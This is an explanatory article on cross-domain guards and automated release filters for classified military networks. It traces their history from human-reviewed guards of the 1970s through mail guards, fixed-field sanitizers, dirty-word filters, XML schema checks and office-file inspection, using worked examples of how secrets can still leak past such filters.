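# Cross-domain guards and automated release filters in classified networks

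## What a guard does between classified networks

A guard is a device that connects two networks of different classification and checks each item of data against a release policy before moving it from one to the other. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their classified networks apart from one another and from the internet, but people on those networks still need to send data to and from other networks, such as a weather forecast up to a planning staff or a delivery schedule down to a civilian contractor. Without a guard, somebody carries the file across on a disc or memory stick.

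Guards are a type of cross-domain solution. The US National Security Agency (NSA) houses the office that writes the American requirements for these systems. The NSA web page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* defines cross-domain solutions as controlled interfaces for accessing or transferring information between different security domains, manually or automatically.

### Levels, caveats and security domains

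The US Government classifies information at three levels, set by executive order according to the harm disclosure could cause. Officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. All other information is unclassified, though it may not be public.

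A marking can include release caveats as well as a classification level. These caveats restrict who may receive an item, even among people with the required clearance. "Releasable To" limits an item to named countries, and "Originator Controlled" lets the organization that wrote it decide whether it can be shared further.

A security domain is a network or system that runs at one security level, under one policy and one authority. The level includes any caveats, so two Secret networks with different caveats are separate domains. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Department of Defense briefing, gives as examples the three main American networks, the separate Secret networks that the United States shares with particular allies, and the data bus inside a vehicle.

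The three American networks that recur throughout this subject are the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network (NIPRNet) and the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) (US Army, 2025), and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS). JWICS carries Top Secret material and "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence that only people with a further, specific approval may see.

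When two domains connect, engineers call the more trusted one the high side and the other the low side. The terms are relative, so SIPRNet is the high side when connected to NIPRNet but the low side when connected to JWICS.

### Why every release is an exception

The classic rule for such networks is that nobody may read information above their own level or write information to a level below it, so information can move up but not down.

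The Bell–LaPadula policy, as the textbook author Gollmann summarizes it, allows no information to flow from high levels to low. It is named after Bell and LaPadula, who laid its mathematical groundwork in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) at MITRE, a US research corporation.

The ban on writing down has a less obvious purpose than the ban on reading up. It protects against programs that may not be trustworthy but have the same access as the person running them. A person with a Secret clearance presumably knows better than to paste secrets into an unclassified file, but a hostile program hidden in a text editor could copy every Secret file its user opens into an unclassified folder without the user noticing. Forbidding all writing down, by people and programs alike, prevents this.

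Followed to the letter, the rule would keep everything that enters a high network there, even a public train timetable that someone copies up to SIPRNet. No organization can work like that, so each one designates a person or machine that it trusts to break the rule. The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires that a "trusted source" approve all data sent to a less classified system, and that the trusted sources be a strictly limited list of people. A guard is a machine trusted to make the same exception, often with a person involved in the process.

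Most classified networks run "system high". Every user holds a clearance for everything on the network, and every item, even a canteen menu, counts as classified at the network's highest level until someone reviews it.

The computers on a system-high network do not keep classification levels apart internally, so nothing about an item proves where its contents came from. Faulty or hostile software could have changed the marking on a file or inserted a Secret paragraph into an unclassified one. An automatic guard therefore has to judge each item by features that an untrusted machine produced. Agencies accept some risk in practice, although a strict reading of system-high doctrine implies that software alone can never safely release anything from such a network. Under the US Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), officials weigh the operational need for each flow of information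 against the risk to every system it touches, and a designated risk authority decides whether that risk is acceptable.

### Three kinds of cross-domain solution, and the firewall

An access solution is a cross-domain solution that lets a person at one desk look into several networks without moving data between them in the sense that matters for release. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down to the lower network and a picture of its screen comes back up, but no files cross. Adam reports that access solutions make up the largest number of units in use. In the typical accident, a user with two networks on one monitor types something secret into the wrong window.

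A transfer solution moves the data itself, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way. Guards are of this kind.

A multilevel solution keeps material of several classifications in a single system. The glossary entry *multi-level cross domain solution*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it by its trusted labeling. Every object carries a label, and the system uses that label and the user's authorizations to decide whether the user may open the object. This is very hard to get right because the labels must stay correct for the life of the information. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls such systems necessarily complex. When the agency last updated the document, in October 2021, it knew of no authorized multilevel solution in Australia.

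Some writers use the word "guard" for a whole cross-domain solution and others for the one filtering component at its core. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a product sold as a guard may lack some of the protections that a complete solution needs. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes a pipeline of functions that build up confidence in the data as it moves, and rejects the picture of a single box between two networks that is supposed to eliminate risk. The pipeline fits the idea of a release path, meaning every step an item passes through on its way from the high side to the low side. Some of those steps, such as an author choosing a marking or a supervisor signing off, happen before the item reaches any guard.

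A guard also resembles a firewall, which controls traffic between a company's network and the internet. Adam says that a firewall closes doors that are normally open, while a cross-domain solution opens doors that are normally closed. A firewall usually joins networks at the same level and decides mainly which connections and services to allow. Once it allows a connection, the original network packets generally flow through. A guard joins networks at different levels, forwards no packets, and inspects the content of each message or file. It can also regrade data, which means changing its classification. A guard must be built to a higher standard than a firewall, and the government runs the testing itself. NIST notes in its catalog of security controls, which STIG Viewer reproduces, that ordinary commercial products generally lack the advanced filtering found in high-assurance guards.

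### One report from SIPRNet to NIPRNet

Suppose a logistics officer on SIPRNet writes a four-sentence report to tell a trucking contractor that a bridge will be closed to heavy vehicles until Friday. The contractor has only an unclassified connection. Nothing in the report is secret, but the officer wrote it on a system-high Secret network, so for now it counts as Secret.

The officer sends the report to the guard. The guard confirms who sent it, ends the network connection there, and extracts the content for inspection. It blocks the report by default and lets it cross only if it satisfies the ruleset, the site's own configuration of what may pass and in what form. The order of the checks varies by site, but a sensible order is as follows.

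1. **Label check.** The report carries a security label, a piece of machine-readable data that gives its classification and permitted recipients. The guard compares the label with what the destination may hold. "Unclassified" passes; "Secret" stops the report there.
2. **Format check.** The guard confirms that the report has exactly the structure its type allows. In myctrl.tools' *AC-4(8) Information Flow Enforcement*, a copy of one US government control, the examples include limits on file length, field size and data type. If the ruleset permits only plain text, a spreadsheet attachment fails.
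3. **Word search.** A dirty-word filter looks for any term on a list of forbidden words and markings, such as a code name or a leftover "SECRET" heading from a pasted paragraph.
4. **Approval.** If the ruleset calls for a person, the guard shows the report to an authorized reviewer. A US defense requirement that ATO Pathways reproduces has the reviewer see the item as it would look in the program that created it. The item waits until the reviewer responds, and a reviewer who approves it still cannot skip the remaining filters.
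5. **Release and log.** The guard opens a separate connection on the low side and sends the content on. It records the item and each decision, so that investigators can later reconstruct what crossed and why.

If the report fails a check, or if one of the filters crashes, the report stays on the high side.

If the officer tries to be helpful and changes one sentence to explain that the bridge is closing because an armored brigade will cross it on Thursday night, the report still passes all three automatic checks. The label still reads "Unclassified" because the officer chose it before adding the explanation. The report is still plain text of a permitted length, and "brigade", "bridge" and "Thursday" are not on any list of forbidden words. The checks cover the declared label, the format and particular strings of letters, but not what the report means.

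Only a reviewer who knows that the brigade's movement is secret can catch it. The US Department of Defense accordingly defines "reliable human review" as review by someone with knowledge of the subject matter. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions, however, that people are bad at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as items become longer or more frequent. A language model can process the meaning of ordinary prose at volume, which makes it an obvious candidate for this step. Whether it would be a sound one is harder to judge, and the record of earlier guards is highly relevant to that question.

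### Misses and false blocks

A guard can make two kinds of error. A miss is an item that it released but should have stopped, and a false block is an item that it stopped but could have released. A guard could easily avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false blocks by releasing everything.

It is hard to keep both missed leaks and false blocks low when nearly all the traffic is harmless. Suppose a guard handles 10,000 items a day, of which ten contain something secret, and its filters catch nine of the ten but wrongly stop one percent of the rest. The guard then misses one secret item a day and blocks about 100 harmless ones, so anyone who examines the stopped items finds roughly eleven harmless ones for every real leak. A reviewer learns to expect that the next alarm will be false too.

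False blocks are also easier to notice than misses. When a guard wrongly blocks a message, the contractor who never got it complains. A miss usually goes unreported, because the recipient may not realize that the text was secret, and a spy who does realize will keep quiet. Operators can therefore count false blocks fairly well from the log and from complaints, but their count of misses is at best a lower bound. Because the complaints are about false blocks, operators are pushed only toward looser rules.

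Tighter rules also create a security risk. One reason Adam gives for installing a cross-domain solution is to reduce the leaks and infections caused by carrying files between networks on removable media. Users will be tempted to go back to memory sticks if the guard keeps rejecting their legitimate reports.

### Secrets going down, malicious content coming up

Misses like the one in the brigade example belong to the first of two threats, the loss of secrets from the high side. The leak may be an accident or the work of an insider, and a filter is less able to stop an insider. An officer who forgets to delete a code name isn't trying to evade the dirty-word filter, but an insider can misspell the name or hide it in the pixels of a photograph. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so a cross-domain solution that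 handles complex file types is unlikely to stop deliberate smuggling entirely. It can only reduce how much gets through in a given time.

A guard must also protect the high network from incoming data. The Bell–LaPadula model lets information move up freely, but it protects only secrecy, and a file from the internet can carry software that corrupts or disables the high network. Label checks and word lists do little against a malicious document. Taking the file apart and rebuilding it without the dangerous parts is more effective. Because incoming and outgoing data need different checks, designers tend to give each direction its own path and filters, often with hardware that physically allows data to flow only one way.

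An attacker can also send malicious software up to the high side to gather secrets and send them back down through the guard. The software can try thousands of phrasings and formats until one passes, and it can attach whatever label the rules require. The guard itself is also a target. Someone on the low side who can crash a filter or force it into an insecure state does not need to defeat its rules.

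## From human reviewers to automatic mail guards, 1970s to 1990s

The first guards relied on a person to decide whether to release each message. In the late 1970s the US Navy and the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid the contractor Logicon to build the ACCAT Guard, named after a Navy testbed for command-and-control systems. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes it as a device for exchanging messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages to the highly classified system passed freely, but those going the other way appeared on the screen of a "Security Watch Officer", who decided whether to declassify each one and let it through.

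Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, describes a larger role for the operators. They monitored the queries that low-side users sent to a high-side database and sanitized the answers, removing or rewriting whatever the low side should not see. In both accounts a person decided what was released to the low side, but the accounts differ on whether anyone checked the traffic going up.

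Several variants followed. The LSI Guard put the same functions on a smaller computer and allowed only one operator. The FORSCOM Guard, which the Army tested, sat between several terminals and one host computer of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), and a single operator screened the traffic for all the terminals. Its software also held information about what a user was probably doing on the host, which made the filtering more accurate. Landwehr reports that it ran well enough for a trial but drew some complaints from users.

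Two guards being planned in 1981, one for NASA's space shuttle planners and one for a Korean air intelligence system, were designed to work without a human reviewer. Their software would track what the user had just done and use that to predict what kind of reply to expect. An editing command produces a stereotyped reply, while a database query can return significant information.

### What the early proofs covered

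The designers hoped for mathematical proof that the software could not leak anything on its own. They planned to run the ACCAT Guard on KSOS, an operating system with a security kernel, a small core that checks every attempt by a program to read or write data. They reasoned that proving the core correct would ensure that no program outside it could break the security rules.

The KSOS kernel enforced the Bell–LaPadula rule, which forbids the releases that a guard has to make. The designers therefore had to add "trusted processes", programs allowed to break the rule. Rushby doubts that the kernel then contributed much, because the guard's security depended on the exempt programs and no formal model established when a program should be exempt. He complains that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove". He also quotes Landwehr's observation that verifying the Guard's trusted processes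 had used far more resources than planned.

By the end of 1981, the proofs were only partial. According to Landwehr, a theorem prover seems to have confirmed the top-level design of the KSOS kernel, but engineers did the sample proofs by hand to link that design to the code. The guard's downgrading program had a formal specification in Gypsy, a language designed for such proofs. KSOS ran poorly with its Unix layer on top, and the FORSCOM Guard, which the Army tried out, and a prototype of the ACCAT Guard both ran on ordinary Unix instead, without a verified kernel.

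Even with a complete proof that the software released no message without the officer's approval, the officer could still have approved the wrong messages.

SIGMA, a message system that the military tried out at its Pacific headquarters, asked users to confirm any action that could cause an insecure flow of information. According to Landwehr's survey, most users confirmed every request without understanding it or thinking about the implications. A watch officer whose job is to review messages may well do better than ordinary users confirming their own actions. But a guard's log would record the same approval whether or not the officer had considered the message carefully.

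### The Mail Guard and its filters

By the 1990s, it was recognized that groups on classified networks were at a disadvantage if they could not exchange e-mail with everyone else, but there were often too many messages for an officer to read. *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith, 1994) describes the Secure Network Server Mail Guard, which Smith's employer, Secure Computing Corporation, built to release mail without a reviewer at the guard. It can connect, for example, a Secret network with an unclassified one. When a message arrives for an address on the other network, the guard runs it through one or more filters and reclassifies it only if it passes.

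Each site defines its own policy by choosing which filters apply in each direction. Smith describes six:

- An address filter compares the sender and recipients with a list of people who may send or receive mail through the guard.
- A label filter searches the body of the message for a line stating its classification. The author has to put the line there.
- An attachment filter allows only certain file types, which can keep out programs that may carry viruses.
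- A review filter looks for a tag and checksum on each attachment, as evidence that special software on the sender's workstation has reviewed the file.
- A signature filter requires a valid digital signature, and can also check that the signer has permission to send mail through the guard.
- An encryption filter requires the sender to have encrypted and signed the message.

None of these examines the message's meaning. Smith advises choosing filters so that a release most likely reflects "the witting act of an authorized individual" rather than an accident or corrupted data. The person writing the message now makes the judgment that an officer at the guard used to make. The guard would still release the logistics officer's sentence about the armored brigade, though a signature would show investigators who sent it.

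Sites need different amounts of evidence of a deliberate act, depending on their networks. Smith suggests that a small, isolated network may need only locked doors and strict control over its software. A larger network may need signatures, because a hostile program could easily insert "Unclassified" at the top of a message.

The encryption filter is harder to defend as a check on releases. Encryption protects a message from eavesdroppers on the low network, but it also hides the contents from any filter. The security practitioner Lawrence Sudduth made this objection in a paper for NIST and the National Computer Security Center's *18th National Information Systems Security Conference* (1995). He wrote that a guard that checks only for proper encryption provides "a very secure channel for potentially classified information" to reach the low side.

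### Why Bell–LaPadula cannot force a message through the filters

A guard's filters are useless if a message can bypass them, and the Bell–LaPadula rule does not prevent this because it considers only security levels. Suppose a guard should check a Secret report's label, then its signature, and then release it. The original report and the copies that have passed one or both checks all count as Secret until the release, so an operating system that enforces only Bell–LaPadula lets any program running at Secret read any of them. The release program could pick up the original and skip both checks without breaking the rule. It also needs an exemption from the ban on writing to lower levels, and if that exemption is general, the operating system no longer limits what the program sends.

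A guard needs a rule that lets information flow from A to C only by way of B. Adding more levels would not provide such a rule. Levels form an order, so if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C.

Rushby describes the same need in a network encryption device. One half of the device handles readable data from a computer, and the other half handles the network. User data must go through the cipher, but the two halves must also exchange packet headers in readable form. The designer therefore has to control which channels the halves use, rather than whether they may communicate at all.

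The Mail Guard runs on LOCK, a high-security system from the mid-1980s that restricts programs through type enforcement. The designers assign a type to each kind of data and specify which programs may read or write each type, and the system blocks all other access. These restrictions apply in addition to the rules about levels. They are set for each program, so two programs running at Secret can have different permissions. If each program can read only what the previous one produced, data has to pass through the programs in a fixed order, an arrangement Smith calls an assured pipeline.

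For the bridge report on its way from SIPRNet to the contractor, the pipeline would work as follows.

1. Mail software on the high side receives the report and puts it in an outgoing queue. This software cannot read messages on the other side of the boundary.
2. A queueing program takes the report from the outgoing queue and submits it for reclassification.
3. Another program runs the filters that the site has chosen. If the report fails, it goes no further.
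4. A release program writes the approved report into an incoming queue on the low side, with the label "Unclassified".
5. A separate copy of the mail software, running at Unclassified, takes the report from that queue and delivers it.

The mail software is an ordinary commercial product and much less trustworthy than the programs in the middle. But an attacker who took over the high-side copy could only put messages in the outgoing queue, and those messages would still have to pass through the filters. No program in the pipeline has the unlimited "root" privileges that would let it escape these restrictions. Mail going up to the high side also passes through filters, where the site can check it for viruses.

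### What the Mail Guard's assurance left out

The main property in Secure Computing's formal analysis was that the guard reclassifies a message if and only if the message passes the filters applied to it. Smith acknowledges that the aim was only to guarantee that the tests always happen, "regardless of how strong or weak the tests themselves might be". Developers built and tested the filters separately, and the proof would hold even for a filter that approved every message.

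The analysis did not show that the commercial network software was free of flaws. To limit the effect of any flaws, the team gave each security level its own copy of the software and each network connection a single label, so a faulty copy could not move data between levels. The analysis also did not guarantee that the guard would be fast or keep running. It did not cover "need to know", the rule that a person with the right clearance must also have a reason to see an item. Each site had to decide how firmly to establish a sender's identity.

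The contract also required the developers to follow the Trusted Software Methodology, a set of rules from the American missile defense program. They could not fully follow about 8 percent of the 438 rules that applied, so they documented the risks and asked the government to approve the exceptions. The official training course taught that perfect compliance was beyond the state of the art.

High assurance did not slow the guard much, at least by the manufacturer's account. In Smith's revised figures, a message took an average of 35 seconds to cross the guard with no filters and 44 seconds with signature checks, and he estimated 47 seconds for encryption. The body of the paper gives 52 seconds for unfiltered mail in both directions. An outside test contractor found that the guard kept up with commercial mail servers. KSOS had aimed to run at about half the speed of ordinary Unix and had fallen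 far short. High assurance had therefore become much more practical in a little over a decade.

### Radiant Mercury and fixed fields

Guards that could change a message's content without a human reviewer first handled messages in rigid formats. The best-known example is Radiant Mercury, a Lockheed Martin product used mainly by the US Navy. According to Sudduth, it rewrites highly formatted telegrams containing sensitive compartmented information so that they carry fewer handling restrictions.

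Suppose an intelligence report on a ship always has four fields: the ship's name, its position, the time, and the sensor that found it. Officials could decide once that the guard may pass the name and time to a less classified network, must round the position to the nearest degree, and must never pass on the sensor. The guard would check that each field holds a permitted kind of value, then write a new report without the sensor field. A sentence typed into the position field would fail the check because it is not a position.

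Fixed fields make automation acceptable because people can make the difficult judgments in advance. They know where the secret will be, can list what else may appear, and can test the rules on examples of every permitted value or range. In ordinary prose, a secret can be in any sentence, in any words, and it may be secret only because of something the sentence leaves out. Sudduth's general rule is that designers can normally automate a behavior if they can model it. The guards of his time generally kept an operator where nobody could model the content of the messages.

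A more secure operating system made a guard harder to break into and its filters harder to bypass, but it did not make free text easier to judge. In August 1981 Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of central intelligence, announced a new center at the NSA to evaluate how far computer systems could be trusted, according to the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Fourth Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative* (1981). In the rating scheme that the NSA later adopted, A1 was the highest rating, followed by B3, B2 and B1. Radiant Mercury ran on a B1 system and rewrote its telegrams automatically. A guard for WWMCCS ran on a stronger B3 system and also sanitized highly formatted files automatically, but many of its other transfers still involved manual review.

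Fixed formats can still leak secrets. A hostile program on the high side could hide a code in the last digits of a ship's position, although rounding the position would remove most of the space for it. The permitted fields may also reveal a secret in combination. If only one satellite could have seen the ship at the reported time, the time and position can identify that satellite even after the sensor's name is deleted. Radiant Mercury's approach therefore depends on how well the people who write the rules foresee such cases.

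### Free text still needed a reader

Sudduth also considered how a guard could handle ordinary e-mail without a reviewer. He imagined a site with more than 5,000 messages a day, where a person would look only at the messages a filter had stopped.

He listed five things that a reviewer would look for while scanning a message:

1. Is it legible English?
2. Does it make sense?
3. Does the subject change unexpectedly?
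4. Does it contain classification markings or other telltale words?
5. Is it complete, with nothing missing and nothing extra?

Sudduth thought only the last two would be relatively easy to automate, using word lists and format rules. Dictionaries and grammar checkers might help with the first two but would need considerable computing power. He suspected that spotting a change of subject might always require a person. Language models can now do much of this work, so that part of his argument is dated.

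But his list was meant only to help the reviewer find accidental spillage, such as four lines of one message ending up in another. He assumed that the reviewer would not question an author's "Unclassified" marking, and that the guard did not have to catch anyone who inserted secrets on purpose. The sentence about the armored brigade would pass all five checks because it is in plain English, makes sense and stays on the subject of the bridge.

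Sudduth proposed making e-mail more like Radiant Mercury's telegrams. A site could require authors to start the subject line with "(u)", mark every paragraph, number the paragraphs in order, and end the message with the word "Unclassified". The guard would hold any message that broke the pattern. He acknowledged that a stricter format would cause more false blocks, because people do not write to a template.

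### A high-assurance guard in 2012, and the cost of changing one

The Mail Guard's approach did not become the norm. In 2012, *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture*, by Heckman, Schell and Reed, complained that most guards on the market ran on weak commodity systems. The government's list of available cross-domain solutions that January had 28 entries, 19 of them for transferring data. The three worked for Aesec, a company promoting a stronger alternative, and based their verdict on what they called a cursory examination. One listed guard used SELinux, a version of Linux with type enforcement. The NSA itself had lent their criticism some support by writing that SELinux was "very unlikely by itself to meet any interesting definition of secure system".

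They also complained that guards were hard to change. Officials generally approved a guard in a single configuration. New hardware, software or transfer rules could invalidate the assumptions behind the approval, and the guard then had to be evaluated again. Sites need such changes constantly, partly because attackers keep looking for new weaknesses.

Aesec's design runs the guard on GEMSOS, an operating system kernel that the NSA had evaluated at A1. The design builds an assured pipeline from integrity labels, which record how far the system can trust a piece of data. Each label can include a set of tags. A program without special permission can read only data that has all the program's own tags, and can write only to places whose tags it holds.

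In the prototype, a message from the high side enters a queue with tag 1. An input program copies it to a buffer with tags 1 and 2. The downgrading program holds both tags, so it cannot read the raw message in the queue, only the copy in the buffer. It sanitizes the message and writes the result to a low-side buffer, also with tags 1 and 2. An output program then adds tag 3 and passes the message on for delivery. A site can add a signature check or a virus scan by inserting another stage with another tag.

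This approach uses only labels to build a pipeline, but it still relies on exemptions. The input and output programs need permission to raise the integrity of data, and the downgrading program needs permission to lower its secrecy. Unlike in the ACCAT Guard's plan, the kernel limits each exemption to a narrow range. Regardless of any errors in its code, a program permitted to downgrade data from Secret to Unclassified cannot access Top Secret data.

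The same separation is supposed to reduce recertification. Evaluators would examine the kernel once and each stage of the pipeline separately. If a site changed one filter, they would evaluate only the new filter and keep their earlier conclusions about the rest, provided the kernel still protected the stages from one another. Several guards could also share one computer, each with its own identifying tag.

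Heckman and colleagues describe an initial prototype and give no measurements of how much time or money this would save. The NSA's evaluation also covered only application programs that worked at a single level, while a guard depends on programs that work across levels. The evaluators did note that GEMSOS kept such programs within their assigned ranges.

The design does less for the filter itself. The paper acknowledges that word searches and sanitizing often need human review as well, because in many cases an algorithm cannot reliably establish that data contains nothing sensitive. It also acknowledges that evaluators must certify, in the context of the whole system, any program that can downgrade data. If that program changes every few months, it needs a new evaluation each time, even when nothing else in the guard has changed.

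## Word lists, labels and file-format checks in the 2000s and 2010s

By 2000 a guard could release messages with fixed fields automatically, but ordinary prose generally still needed a person to read it. Meanwhile, staff on classified networks were putting more of their work into web pages, Word files and slides. Guard builders searched this material for forbidden words, moved what they could into formats with fixed fields, and had authors attach signed labels for a guard to check.

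Most of these filters are still standard. The GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a section of New Zealand's government security manual, lists keyword searches, metadata inspection, and checks of format, value range, file type and protective marking. It also lists manual inspection for suspicious content that an automatic filter could miss.

### How a dirty-word filter works

Comparing a text with a list of forbidden terms is simple. Most of a dirty-word filter's work lies in preparing the text.

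1. The filter extracts the text. It has to collect the words in headers, footnotes and comments as well as those in the main body, and unpack any files inside an archive or attachment. The GCSB advises agencies to decrypt encrypted content for inspection and to block any file that they cannot inspect. A scanned page holds only a picture of words, so the filter needs character recognition to read it. The NSA published a study in 2018 of how guards could use character recognition to find classification markings in images.
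2. The filter normalizes the text. Computers store letters as numbers, and there are several ways to store the same word. The filter converts everything to one standard form so that a listed term matches however the file encodes it.
3. The filter searches for each term. The site decides whether capital letters matter and whether a term must be a whole word, so that "secret" does not match "secretary".
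4. The filter applies exceptions. A site might allow "secret" in "Secret Service", for example.
5. If any match remains, the guard quarantines the item. Under the GCSB rules, a trusted person other than the originator must review and approve it before it can cross. The agency also recommends a formal process for exceptions, because some suspicious-looking items have a legitimate reason to cross.

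Suppose an air base's list contains the usual classification markings and the code name HERON, which stands for the secret arrival of a fighter squadron. A supply clerk on the high side writes to a civilian caterer:

> Please deliver breakfast for 400 more people each day from Thursday. Take the extra meals to the north hangar, which is reopening. The runway road will be closed to vans at night.

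The paragraph contains no listed term, so the filter releases it. But anyone who knows that the north hangar was built for fighters can work out roughly what is arriving, how many people are coming with it, and when. The clerk then writes a second message:

> A heron has nested beside the main road. Vans should use the west gate until the end of April.

The filter wrongly blocks this message. The site could prevent that by matching HERON only in capitals, but the filter would then miss a message in which a clerk typed the code name in lower case.

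No such adjustment would catch the message about breakfasts, because all its words are ordinary. Adding "breakfast" and "hangar" to the list would stop much of the base's routine mail. The secret depends on facts outside the message, such as what the hangar was built for, and a word list cannot supply them. The filter is much better at catching a paragraph pasted from a Secret report with its marking still attached.

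### Moving data into fields that a machine can check

Fixed fields avoid much of this difficulty, and in the early 2000s a new format, XML (Extensible Markup Language), made them practical for far more kinds of data. XML represents data as text, with named tags around each piece. For example, a program can find a bridge's weight limit because it sits between two tags labeled "weight limit".

In *Security Guards for the Future Web* (2004), Reed, Bryson and colleagues at MITRE concluded that most web pages did not have enough structure for a machine to judge whether they were releasable. People had to review them instead, and this bottleneck delayed releases. The team recommended moving web content into formats such as XML, with rules tight enough for a machine to do the review.

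They built on a MITRE prototype called GSIX (Guarded Sharing of Information with XML). Its main steps, and some further checks that the team and the GCSB recommend, show how a guard can handle structured data. Suppose the logistics officer on SIPRNet reports the bridge closure as an XML record instead of a paragraph. The record contains the bridge number, the start date, the end date, the weight limit and the unit that asked for the closure. The trucking contractor is allowed to see everything except the unit.

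1. The guard notes the sender and recipient, removes the record from its electronic envelope and identifies the type of record. It blocks anything it cannot identify.
2. It looks up the policy for that type, sender and recipient, and assembles the checks that the policy requires.
3. It validates the record against a schema, a formal description of which fields may appear, in what order, and what each may contain. The bridge number must be four digits, for instance. A record with an unexpected field fails.
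4. It checks that the values are in range. The start date must fall within the next 30 days, and the weight limit must be one of eight standard limits. Some rules connect two fields, such as a rule that the closure must last between one and ten days. Ordinary schema languages can struggle to express such rules, and the NSA published guidance in 2012 on using a rule-based language, Schematron, for them.
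5. It builds a new record by copying the permitted fields from the old one, leaving out the name of the unit.
6. It checks the new record against a second schema, written for the low side, which has no field for the unit. Reed and colleagues recommend this step because the program that sanitizes the record may fail to remove everything it should.
7. It puts the new record in a new envelope and sends it.

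Rebuilding an item from its permitted parts is safer than deleting its forbidden parts, because any feature of the format that the designers forgot is left out instead of let through. For example, an author can put an XML comment almost anywhere in a document, and a schema cannot control where it appears or what it contains, so Reed and colleagues recommend that guards remove comments unless a person has reviewed them. The prototype also discarded the original envelope, whose headers can hold information unrelated to the message.

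MITRE demonstrated the prototype with a gazetteer, a service that returns a place's coordinates and type, such as town or river. The guard gave one user the full answer, removed the coordinates for another, removed the type for a third, and refused a fourth user's request. The demonstration showed that one guard could apply a different policy to each user, but it did not test security, because the prototype identified users by a simple username and did not protect messages from tampering.

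### Weak schemas and the remarks field

A format check is only as strict as its schema, and many schemas were loose. According to Reed and colleagues, commercial developers often put no constraints on the requests sent to their web services, because the application would reject a bad one. Tools could generate schemas automatically, but the results were usually too general for a guard. If a schema requires only that a field contain text, a classified sentence about an armored brigade will pass the check.

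The NSA warned in 2011 that poorly written schemas can undermine even the best-designed cross-domain solution. It noted that data may need a stricter schema when it crosses between domains than when it stays within one. Somebody has to write that schema by hand and maintain it. Reed and colleagues expected almost every change to an application to require a matching change at the guard. Each new service needed at least two new message types, one for requests and one for replies, and the guard's developer often had to add them.

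People on both sides will also want a remarks field, because no form covers every case. The guard can limit the field's length and the characters it accepts, but the contents are still prose, which is the problem the structured format was supposed to solve. NSA guidance on JSON, another text format for structured data, accordingly says that schema validation is not enough and that sites must also search for dirty words and scan for viruses.

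Some guards deliberately do less than the MITRE prototype. Isode's *M-Guard*, a commercial guard for XML messages, accepts or rejects messages but never changes them. The sending application has to remove forbidden fields and put the text in standard form. The guard then repeats the normalization and rejects the message if anything changes. The company argues that a guard with less to do is more secure and cheaper to approve. But every sending application at the site must then follow the boundary's rules, and one forbidden field stops the whole message.

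### Hidden content in office files

Unlike a bridge record, which has five fields that anyone can read, a Word file contains far more than its author sees on the screen. It can hold the names of everyone who edited it, comments, earlier wording the author thought was gone, and the whole spreadsheet behind a small chart.

The NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) describes three mistakes that cause most accidental disclosures from Word and PDF files. People cover text with a black rectangle or black highlighting, which works on paper but leaves the words in the file. They cover or shrink an image, which also leaves the original in the file. They overlook the metadata, which can be as sensitive as the document itself and had already led to compromises. These mistakes caused several of the leaks that later became public.

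Converting the file to PDF did not necessarily solve the problem. If an image had been placed over text, the usual conversion software kept the text underneath. It also copied the document's properties by default, and an optional setting embedded the entire original Word file in the PDF. Microsoft offered a tool for removing hidden data, but the NSA warned that it missed some metadata and that relying on such tools could give "a false sense of security".

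The agency's own procedure required much manual work. The reviewer made a copy of the document, turned off change tracking, and deleted each sensitive passage, replacing it with meaningless filler if the layout mattered. The reviewer then copied what remained into a blank document, ideally section by section, and converted the new document to PDF with the risky settings turned off. This copying leaves behind most of what the old file had accumulated, much as a guard does when it copies permitted fields into a new record.

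For a guard to do this automatically, its designers need to know every place where a format can hold data. In a research-award abstract reposted by Inknowvation, the contractor Dolphin Technology says it built a simple inspection tool for a guard called ISSE that recognized five types of hidden information in Microsoft Office files. The company then identified at least thirteen other ways of hiding information in them.

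Between 2010 and 2018 the NSA published guides for developers of inspection software, with separate volumes for Office, PDF, web pages and many image, audio and video formats. The guides generally sort the dangers into data hiding, data disclosure and data attack. In the bridge example, an insider who conceals the brigade's route inside a map image is hiding data. An officer who sends the map without realizing that it records where someone took the photograph is disclosing data. A file that takes over the recipient's computer when opened is a data attack.

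An ordinary format check does little about these dangers because the format itself allows them. According to the NSA, Word can store arbitrary data in an Office 2007 document, including video, sound and hidden text. That version introduced a new file format, a ZIP archive of XML files with a published schema, but Lagadec, in *OpenDocument and Open XML security (OpenOffice.org and MS Office 2007)*, found that it had many of the same security problems as the older formats. Microsoft notes in *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* that a document can contain custom XML data that is not visible in the document. The NSA also found variable-length fields that needed inspection in the military's own image format, even though its standard defines the format down to the byte.

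Converting a file to a simpler format avoids some of this work. The GCSB considers conversion a more secure way to deal with malicious content than sanitizing the original file, and suggests turning slides into images, spreadsheets into plain tables and PDFs into plain text. Conversion also helps prevent accidental disclosure if the new format cannot store the hidden content, as plain text cannot store a revision history. However, the recipient loses features such as spreadsheet formulas, and slides converted to images cannot be searched for words without character recognition. The agency also lists converting Word files to PDF, but this simplifies them much less, as the NSA's experience shows.

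None of these methods changes the visible text. If the clerk's message about breakfasts arrives as a Word file, a guard can remove every comment and earlier draft, convert the file to plain text, and still release the secret.

### Signed labels

Guards that rely on labels leave the judgment about content to whoever applied the label. Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) worked on this approach throughout the 2010s. *SOA Pilot 2011* (Haakseth, 2012) reports on a demonstration that used a prototype XML guard for secure exchange between domains. FFI's *Oasis demonstration* applied signed labels to exchanges between military and civilian systems.

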